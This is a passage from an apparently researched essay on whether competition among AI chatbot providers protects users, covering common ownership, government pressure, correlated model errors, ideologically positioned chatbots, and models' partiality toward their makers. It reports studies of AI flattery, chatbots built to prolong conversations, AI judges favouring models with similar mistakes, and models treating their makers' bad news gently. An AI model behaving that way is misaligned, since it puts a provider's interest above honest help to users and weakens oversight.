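The best-known evidence comes from airlines. In 2018, the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that American air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Their measure of common ownership combined investors' holdings with the airlines' market shares. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disagreed after re-examining the data in 2022, because they found that the market shares accounted for the link with fares. Another group of economists studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies pursuing their own profits than with companies pursuing their shared investors' profits.

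Critics also doubt the mechanism, because a fund that owns a few percent of every airline rarely tells any of them what to charge, and managers may not know or care what else their shareholders own. None of this research measured whether companies gave customers honest advice.

The theory of competing advisers suggests that common ownership isn't always bad for users. In the first example, an investor with equal shares in both drug makers would want the doctor to get honest advice, because the two companies' biases cancel. If a hundred providers all want a user to spend another hour online, an investor with equal shares in them would want that too. Common ownership does the most damage where each provider wants the user's business for itself and must serve her well to get it, because the investor doesn't mind which provider she chooses.

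Suppliers have a clearer interest in total AI use growing. Nvidia sells chips to most of the large developers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent them computing power and sell the developers' models on commission. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. A cloud company that works with several developers gains when customers use AI more, whichever model they prefer, just as the three drug makers gained from any prescription.

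The contracts weaken this incentive in the short run. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much computing power it uses. An extra hour of use that doesn't help the user earns Amazon nothing more under that commitment, although it may lead to a larger contract later.

Suppliers could also influence a developer by threatening its access to chips. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power. None of these reports describes a supplier using that power to change the advice a model gives.

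### When governments push providers the same way

By penalizing certain answers, a government can give every provider the same interest in avoiding them. This weakens the guarantee that competition gives users. If the penalty is severe enough to close a company, users have no guarantee on the subjects it covers.

Since August 2023, China has required chatbots for the general public to uphold "core socialist values" and has forbidden them to produce content that could undermine the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should check that their models refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions the models are not supposed to answer. Someone who wants a full account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown won't get a better one by switching between officially approved chatbots. The companies can still compete to give the best help with mathematics, where honest answers carry no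 penalty.

The American government has relied on its power as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as one dogma that models should not favour. The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, and a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. But the large American providers all want federal contracts, and training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so some may adjust the model they offer the public as well.

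Whether that would hurt users depends on how officials apply the order. Most users want truthful answers, and if the companies' models already share a political slant, requiring neutrality could reduce it. But if officials treat their own party's views as neutral, the requirement would replace one shared slant with another.

Governments can also pressure a single company. In 2026, the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some of its models' guardrails, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Other providers can see from this that they could be penalized for a similar refusal.

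### When a common rule helps

A rule for all providers can also correct a bias they share. In the earlier example, each provider got 0.4 times the user's utility, plus 0.6 whenever she spent another hour online. Suppose a government charges every provider t for each such hour. In a bad hour, a provider gets 0.6 − t if she continues and 0.4 if she stops, so with any charge above 0.2 it does better if she stops. In a good hour, it gets 1 − t if she continues and nothing if she stops, so it still does better if she continues, as long as the charge is below 1.

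Honest advice is best for every provider if the charge is between 0.2 and 1. If the charge is above 1, every provider would want her to stop even when the hour would be good for her, and the government would have created a shared bias in the opposite direction.

This charge would work even if only one provider had to pay it. That provider would deploy an honest model, and the user would choose it. A rule against training on chats, however, would need to cover every provider. In the example where training adds 3 to a chatbot's value and reduces privacy by 5, a provider that had to stop alone would lose its customers. If all providers had to stop, none would lose customers to another and every user would gain 2. So a government needs to regulate all the providers when competition drives the harmful practice, but may need to change the interests of only one when the providers simply prefer it.

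Existing privacy law does some of this. All six companies in King and colleagues' study must let Californians see and delete the personal information the companies hold about them, but California doesn't forbid the companies to collect it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a stronger measure, a tax on all trade in personal data. The tax helps if the trade does more harm than good overall, but otherwise it can prevent exchanges that would have benefited everyone. They suggest instead that an intermediary process people's data before a platform receives it, removing whatever the data reveals about others who have chosen not to share theirs. In the example of the two sisters, the elder could then sell her data without exposing the younger.

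A mistaken rule is as hard for users to escape as a shared bias, because no provider is allowed to offer an alternative. So it matters who writes the rules and what the writers want.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments: each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The companies will also meet regularly to set common standards.

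A common rule makes sense for safety work, because a company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow the development of its most advanced models unless the whole industry does. But the accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, so each company could still gain by doing less than it promised. The accord does allow for its commitments to become law later.

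It names the dangers of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. It doesn't mention flattery, the use of people's conversations, or advice that favours the provider. The signatories have less reason to want common rules for those. Amazon and Microsoft, whose chatbots King and colleagues also examined, did not sign.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers had complained about the secrecy of an earlier stage of this process, when the White House met the largest AI companies in August to settle how it would deal with their most advanced models. If the largest providers help to write standards that only they can afford to meet, the rules could keep out a newcomer whose interests differ from theirs.

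## Do common training methods give rival models the same biases?

Two companies with opposed commercial interests could still release models that err in the same direction, because they build them in similar ways. A shared bias that neither company intended can break the market alignment condition just as a shared motive can. But a company would usually want to fix an accidental bias if it found one, whereas it has a reason to keep flattery that is profitable.

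### How rival models could become alike

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it from the web. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and Meta's paper on its first Llama model both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the largest source of training data. Developers have since become more secretive about their data, but they all draw on the same web, so the data probably still overlap heavily.

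Developers then train the model on judgments of its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have published work that uses human ratings this way, and some have hired the same contractors. Scale AI, for example, worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta before Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. If a contractor's raters prefer confident, tidy answers, several companies' models may learn to give them.

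Some developers also train on other models' answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of training on their models' answers without permission. A developer can do this by accident, since the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots.

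Companies also compete on the same public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Researchers reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Companies that release whichever version scores best are all selecting for the same voters' tastes. Researchers also take their methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its work on training from human ratings, joined Anthropic in 2024.

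These links between companies are well documented, but their effect on the models has mostly been inferred, because companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to separate one cause from another.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict people's preferences and used to grade a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models built on the open model Llama favoured "agency", roughly competence and getting things done, while those built on Google's open model Gemma favoured "communion", or warmth and connection. The difference remained when both learned from the same preference data in the same way. Shared ratings therefore don't necessarily erase differences from earlier training, but developers who start from the same open model may inherit the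 same biases.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested whether reinforcement learning makes models' errors more alike, using three small open models as judges, each with two kinds of prompt. After training, the average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was much lighter than what large companies use, so this result doesn't rule out an effect in their models.

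### Do models' preferences converge?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of 23 models. The researchers showed each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which it preferred. From these choices, they estimated a utility for every outcome. The better two models did on a broad test of knowledge, the more similar their utilities were, even if they came from different families. The researchers suggest overlapping training data as the cause, but they didn't test this.

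Part of the trend could come from stronger models choosing more consistently, because noise in weaker models' choices makes their preferences look less alike than they are. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If half of the variation in each model's measured preferences is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4, but if a tenth is noise, it will be 0.72.

Models' preferences also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across deployment contexts, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Two models that agree on a questionnaire given without a deployment context may therefore disagree when one is deployed as a tutor and the other as a shopping assistant.

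Convergence is harmful only if models converge on something their users don't want. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It would be harmful if other models came to share that preference, but not if they all came to prefer fewer deaths.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models expressed nearly the same mix of values across 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. This similarity alone is little proof that common training methods give models the same biases, because the models' average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with those of 47 people. These figures compare totals for ten broad values, so they could hide many disagreements about particular dilemmas.

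### Do models make the same mistakes?

When questions have a right answer, researchers can set aside the cases in which models agree because they are right, using a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly and err independently, they will give the same answer about 81.3 percent of the time. The measure is 0 if they agree exactly that often and 1 if they always agree. If they agreed on 90.7 percent of questions, about halfway between 81.3 and 100, it would be 0.5.

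Goel and colleagues applied a version of this measure to 130 models, using two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

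*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two of the 71 models on a leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to this rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5. A Google model and one from a company called Writer had no publicly known link, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

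Two models can easily give the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers look plausible to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares how often a pair's wrong answers match with how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match. This shows what the two models have in common with each other, but it removes any mistake that all models tend to make. Those mistakes matter most to a user who wants to know whether switching provider will help.

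Numerical estimates also show whether a model guessed too high or too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than models from different families. Averaging the estimates of all 15 models didn't reduce their typical bias at all. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the typical bias by a factor of nearly four.

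Larger models from 2026 also make similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to decide which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, including three of Google's, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. A second opinion from a weaker model may therefore be more independent than one from another company's best model, though the weaker model will also be wrong more often.

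Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent). A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2 percent. Correlations between pairs can therefore understate how often a user would get no correct answer from any model. But 17 problems are a small sample, and a mistake in the official solution or the grading would also make every model appear to fail.

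### When agreement isn't a bias

Mistakes in the official verdicts could also explain much of the correlation between the three leading judges' errors. Suppose 4 percent of the official verdicts are wrong, and all three models correctly disagree with them. On the other questions, each model errs independently 4 percent of the time. Each model then appears to be right 92 percent of the time, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.49, even though their real errors are unrelated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that deliberately corrupting up to 10 percent of the official verdicts hardly changed the correlation among its small open models. But those models were right only 63 percent of the time, so wrong official verdicts accounted for a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

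Rival models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. However, a high correlation doesn't by itself show that the models share a bias, because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. If three forecasters correctly give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three are off by the same amount. Forecasters who always gave the correct probability would therefore have an error correlation of 1.

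Agreement among models can also harm the people they evaluate, but this harm doesn't show that the models are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for an interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and any good recruiter would have rejected them.

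In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers get about 0.1 and identical ones get 1. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. The models often described time as a river, and two of them began a description of phone cases with some of the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on synthetic text may be responsible, but say the causes remain unclear.

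Any two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest averages in the original study are about what we would expect if models had different ideas. Some similarity remained unexplained, because pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

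When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 percent of the models' metaphors for time included a river. People might also choose a river often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, but nobody knows whether they would do so less than the models. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of their participants had used a language model.

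### Differences between companies

If models from different companies had the same character, users would gain little by switching. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) found that their characters differ. He gave 18 models from six developers short passages with a blank and five ways to fill it, and scored their choices from 1 to 5. On 14 of the test's 18 scales, a high score meant more of a fault, such as sycophancy or treating a weak argument as equal to a strong one.

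The developers' average scores came in a similar order on most of these 14 scales. Anthropic's models had the lowest or second-lowest average on 13, and Meta's had the highest on 10. For flattery about moral questions, Anthropic averaged 1.48 and Meta 2.03. The developers' order was not consistent on opinion scales, which had no correct answers.

Several of the 14 scales measure closely related faults, so they aren't 14 separate tests. One small Llama model accounts for much of Meta's poor results, and a larger Llama model did better than all of Anthropic's models at weighing arguments by their strength. On overconfidence, every developer's average was between 1.85 and 1.98, so changing provider would hardly have helped.

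Where the companies differed, their models had the same fault to different degrees. A difference in degree may be enough to protect users, as it was in the example of another hour online, where one provider's bias was too mild to change what it wanted the user to do. These scores don't show whether any company's bias, including Anthropic's, is that mild.

In 2025, Jifan Zhang, John Schulman and other researchers found clearer differences in character when they stress-tested model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests that set one legitimate value against another, and found over 70,000 cases in which the models' responses differed substantially. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency and Google's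 favoured emotional depth. The researchers designed the requests to force such choices, so the models may differ less in ordinary use.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* put 150,000 survey questions to each of 106 models and found that leading models differed in their values. GPT-5 put most weight on stimulation, Claude Opus 4.6 on achievement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. These differences may not last, because successive versions from the same family also had different values. Training to follow instructions moved Qwen models towards the average human respondent but moved earlier Llama models in quite different directions.

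New versions can also reduce faults that rivals share. Bosnjakovic compared older and newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI across major releases and found less of a fault in the newer model in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is consistent with the faults being accidents that companies wanted to fix.

Companies can fix only the faults they notice, however, and they increasingly use AI models to grade other models. After accounting for the models' accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A company that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore miss faults that the two models share.

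Some models may still be independent enough to check each other. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models deviated in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. Future work could usefully test whether this also holds for advice in which users have something at stake.

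### Many platforms, few models

The number of AI products overstates the number of different models, because many companies build their products on another company's model. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a market in which platforms choose from a shared pool of models and users go to the platform that serves them best. A platform earns more when it attracts more users and serves them better. Users choose at random between platforms that serve them equally well.

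Suppose there are two platforms and two equally large groups of users, writers and programmers. The numbers come from one of Wei and colleagues' examples and measure how well each model serves each group.

| Users | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Programmers | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With only the first two models in the pool, one platform offers Model 1 and attracts all the writers, and the other offers Model 2 and attracts all the programmers. Users get 0.85 on average. If both offered Model 2, they would share both groups, and the platform that gave up Model 1 would earn less.

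When Model 3 arrives, the writers' platform switches to it because it serves writers slightly better. The programmers' platform now earns 0.40 (half of the users times 0.80), but it can earn 0.42 by switching to Model 3 too and taking half of each group. Both platforms end up with the same model. Writers gain 0.01, programmers lose 0.03, and the average falls to 0.84, even though there are more models to choose from.

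In this example, a third platform would restore some variety. It would earn 0.28 if it also offered Model 3, but 0.40 if it offered Model 2, because it would get all the programmers. The average would then rise to 0.855. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with five image-generating models and six groups of users, adding platforms also increased variety and made users better off. Adding models to the pool increased variety only if they differed enough from the existing ones.

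Adding platforms does not add variety when one model is the best for every group. In another of Wei and colleagues' examples, one model scores 0.60 with the first group and 0.65 with the second, while the other scores 0.70 and 0.95. A platform that offered the first model would have no users, so every platform offers the second, whether there are two platforms or a hundred. That is good for users if the second model really is better for them, but not if it only seems better because it flatters them.

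Even when platforms choose different models, they can choose only from those available. If all of those models have the same blind spot, switching to another app built on one of them won't help users avoid it.

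## What do ideologically positioned chatbots add, and what do they leave out?

A few companies market their chatbots as disagreeing with everyone else's. Vice President JD Vance made the case for them in a speech after the 2026 midterm elections, which The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* quotes at length. He said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, are extremely secular and extremely progressive. If he is right, the providers share a bias, and the market might need a conservative newcomer. Collina and colleagues' theory covers such political motives, since they mention providers that want users to vote for a particular candidate.

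### Who makes them, and how

xAI's Grok is the best known. Musk promotes it as truth-seeking and opposed to "woke" ideas, and xAI trains the underlying model itself. The company has changed Grok's politics partly through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In July 2025, new instructions told Grok to assume that some media information is biased, and users noticed a shift to the right, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI withdrew some of its instructions. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) lets the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and give a non-partisan one.

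Gab, a right-wing social network, offers a model called Arya. Its chief executive, Andrew Torba, calls right-wing answers "a foundational feature" in an email quoted by the Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism. Gab appears to give Arya this leaning mainly by *fine-tuning*, training an existing model further on chosen examples. Gab is small, so it probably starts from an open-weight model that someone else built. The Antisemitism Research Center, another campaigning group, calls Gab's AI a fringe tool.

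Truth Social, President Trump's social network, has an assistant called Truth Search AI. The network's owner said it would make the site more vital to the "Patriot Economy", according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. Perplexity, a mainstream AI search company, supplies the technology, and the political leaning comes from the choice of sources. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) found that searches may return only a narrow set of outlets that typically support Trump. Android Authority compared the tool with Perplexity's own and found that Fox News, Newsmax and The Epoch Times were often its main or only sources, but the reviewer saw no significant bias in the answers.

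Religious assistants also rely on selected sources. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism from a library of church documents. That year, several Indian developers used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build chatbots that answer in the manner of Krishna in the Bhagavad Gita. In 2025, the state-owned Saudi company Humain combined religious and national aims when it launched Humain Chat as an Arabic-first assistant that reflects Islamic values. The assistant runs on ALLaM, a Saudi model whose early versions built on Meta's Llama.

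Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train their own models and don't market them abroad on political grounds, but Chinese government rules shape the models' answers on certain subjects. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, other companies can undo some of this influence. Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics.

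### How far the answers differ

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how slanted models seem to the people who read their answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models' answers on 30 topics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted to the left, followed by xAI's, even though xAI advertised unbiased answers. Raters found Google's and DeepSeek's models close to neutral.

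That study preceded the July 2025 changes to Grok. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) put questions from the same study to newer models and asked for answers of at most 30 words. The table combines his results with figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

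| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok gave far more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which China uses, so its leanings on American questions probably come from its training data rather than from the Chinese government. Left-leaning and right-leaning are crude categories. The Decoder points out that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, and leaving out such a position may serve the user well.

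The result for Arya seems to conflict with an earlier test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on one quiz and at the far-right end of the scale on the other. The different methods may explain the discrepancy. Brookings questioned the chatbots that customers use and made them choose from a list of answers. Schaul sent his questions directly to the models with his own system prompt, so his test may have missed any leaning that came from Gab's instructions. A model can also pick the conservative option in a quiz and still fall back on familiar left-leaning arguments when writing a paragraph.

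Arya's quiz answers were unstable, too. Brookings asked each question three times, and Arya's answers varied on 42.5 percent of them. It also garbled some of the options, turning "strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Gab has since advertised a "right-wing" Arya by running the Post's test on it, according to *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, a personal blog that sympathises with the product.

Restricting Truth Search AI's sources changed its citations more than its conclusions. It cited conservative outlets in the Brookings test, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes.

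Grok's leaning depends on the topic. The New York Times compared versions of Grok from May and July 2025. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (summarised in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). Grok also moved right on one of Brookings' two quizzes but was classed as an "establishment liberal" on the other. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in longer role-played conversations, and Grok was the only one that leaned right. In Schaul's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

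Mainstream developers may offer users little political variety. Bosnjakovic tested how favourably models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral complete passages about Trump's conduct as president, and found no meaningful difference between the five companies.

### What counts as a new interest

In the theory, a product adds something if its maker wants users to reach different conclusions, even if its model doesn't yet lead them there. Musk and Torba clearly want that. OpenAI wants no political bias in any direction, according to its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). So the conservative products widen the range of providers' interests on political and cultural questions, and they may bring some users' interests inside the convex hull for the first time.

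But the market alignment condition has to hold in every row of the table, so a new provider must oppose the existing bias on each topic where that bias matters. If existing providers lean left, one that leans right on taxes but left on abortion offsets their bias only on taxes. American models can also fill the gaps that censorship leaves in Chinese models.

The new provider must also be able to give better answers than its rivals. If a conservative company can't get its model to argue conservative positions well, it can't attract users by supplying what other chatbots leave out. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers, which would explain why Musk has found it so hard to change Grok's political leaning.

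Fine-tuning can change a model's political bias, however. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users argued with language models. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Fine-tuning on different political texts could largely erase this difference or reverse it.

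A chatbot with a new political position doesn't always come from a new provider. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the answer to disputes over neutrality was to let users personalise ChatGPT. Assistants already respond to users' politics to some extent. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users who differed only in their stated politics asked the same questions, and the answers varied with those politics. A conservative version of ChatGPT would still belong to OpenAI, which would have the same interest in what the user pays, how long she stays and what it learns about her.

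A user also doesn't always need a provider with the opposite bias. As in the earlier example of another hour online, one provider whose bias is mild enough can be sufficient. A conservative who wants to hear both sides of an argument may do better with Gemini than with Arya, as long as she can tell which one serves her better.

### Opposed on politics, agreed on use

Suppose a user has to decide how to vote on a local tax and whether to spend another hour discussing politics with her chatbot. A wrong vote lowers her utility by 0.3, and a wasted hour lowers it by 0.1. A left-leaning provider gains 0.4 if she votes yes, and a right-leaning one gains 0.4 if she votes no. Both gain 0.3 if she spends the extra hour, no matter whose chatbot she uses. Each provider also values her utility as she does. The table shows only the providers' additional gains.

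| The user's choice | Left provider's bias | Right provider's bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes and stop | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Vote no and stop | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Vote yes and continue | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Vote no and continue | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In the last column, the providers' biases cancel out on politics, so her vote makes no difference, but they don't cancel out on use, so another hour still adds 0.3.

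If the left's chatbot talks her into a mistaken yes, its provider gains 0.1 (the 0.4 minus her loss of 0.3). The right's provider loses 0.7, so it has a reason to show her the mistake. But a wasted hour leaves each provider 0.2 better off, so neither has a reason to warn her.

On a graph with politics on the horizontal axis and use on the vertical axis, the two providers are on either side of the user, both at a height of 0.3. The weighted averages of their positions form a horizontal line that passes above her. Adding libertarian, socialist and nationalist chatbots with the same business model would lengthen the line without lowering it. Only a provider that wants her to spend less time, or at least doesn't profit from her spending more, can bring the convex hull down to her position.

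In an experiment reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) made a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from the same OpenAI model by changing its system prompt and the news outlets it could search. They also told both chatbots to end with a question that would keep the user talking, and the chatbots did so in 97.3 percent of first replies.

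Existing ideologically positioned chatbots have commercial incentives similar to those of their mainstream rivals. xAI sells subscriptions and animated companions, and Musk told advertisers in 2025 that Grok's answers would carry ads. Truth Social's owner also sells advertising. X has let xAI train Grok on its users' posts by default since 2024, and DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to train on users' chats. None of these companies obviously gains when a user relies on AI less.

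Some religious assistants could be an exception. If a church pays for one and would rather its members attend services than spend time on their phones, its interests differ from other providers' on the vertical axis as well. But a company that sells an assistant to believers by subscription needs them to keep using it.

### Models that go easy on their makers

Providers also differ in whose reputation they want to protect. In *Corporate Loyalty* (September 2026), Finke and Casper tested whether models treat bad news about their own makers more gently. They collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models from those companies discuss them, using 25 requests. One request asked whether the story was a reason to cancel a subscription, and another asked whether the company needed new leadership. AI judges scored how favourable each reply was to the company in the story.

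Finke and Casper then estimated each company's *partiality*, which is 1 if its models are as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about other companies, and 0 if they treat all the companies alike.

| Company | Partiality of its models |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
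| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically clear, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. xAI, which advertises truth-seeking most prominently, had the most partial models. Its figure amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the judges' five-point scale, compared with about 0.14 for OpenAI. At each of the four companies, the newest and most capable models were the least partial, although they may also have been better at recognising a test.

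Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended this. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or do so accidentally, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. The models might also have developed the tendency on their own. The measure also can't separate leniency towards a model's own maker from harshness towards rivals. When Finke and Casper gave DeepSeek's newest model an article about OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had harvested OpenAI's data, the model dismissed the complaint as a competitor's unproven claim and brought up the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI.

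Rivalry can correct this kind of bias because the bias differs by provider. xAI would like a user to think well of it, but Google and OpenAI don't share that wish, and they may gain a customer if she thinks worse of xAI. She is unlikely to notice a slightly gentle tone in one conversation, but she can avoid the bias without detecting it because she knows which company made each model. She can ask Gemini about xAI and Grok about Google. In the experiment, Claude sometimes helped by pointing out that Anthropic had made it and that the user should weigh its answer accordingly.

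Switching providers would not help a user if every chatbot were equally lenient towards the whole AI industry. Suppose she wants to know whether Congress should regulate AI companies more strictly, or whether her daughter's school should do without chatbots. A yes to either question could hurt every provider, and she would get the same gentle answer from each chatbot. The study would not have found this bias because it compared how models treat their own makers with how they treat other AI companies. If every model were too kind to all seven companies by the same amount, every partiality score would be zero. To find the bias, researchers would have to compare stories about AI companies with equally damaging stories about, say, airlines or banks, and use readers with no stake in either as a baseline.

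### If users choose the chatbot that agrees with them

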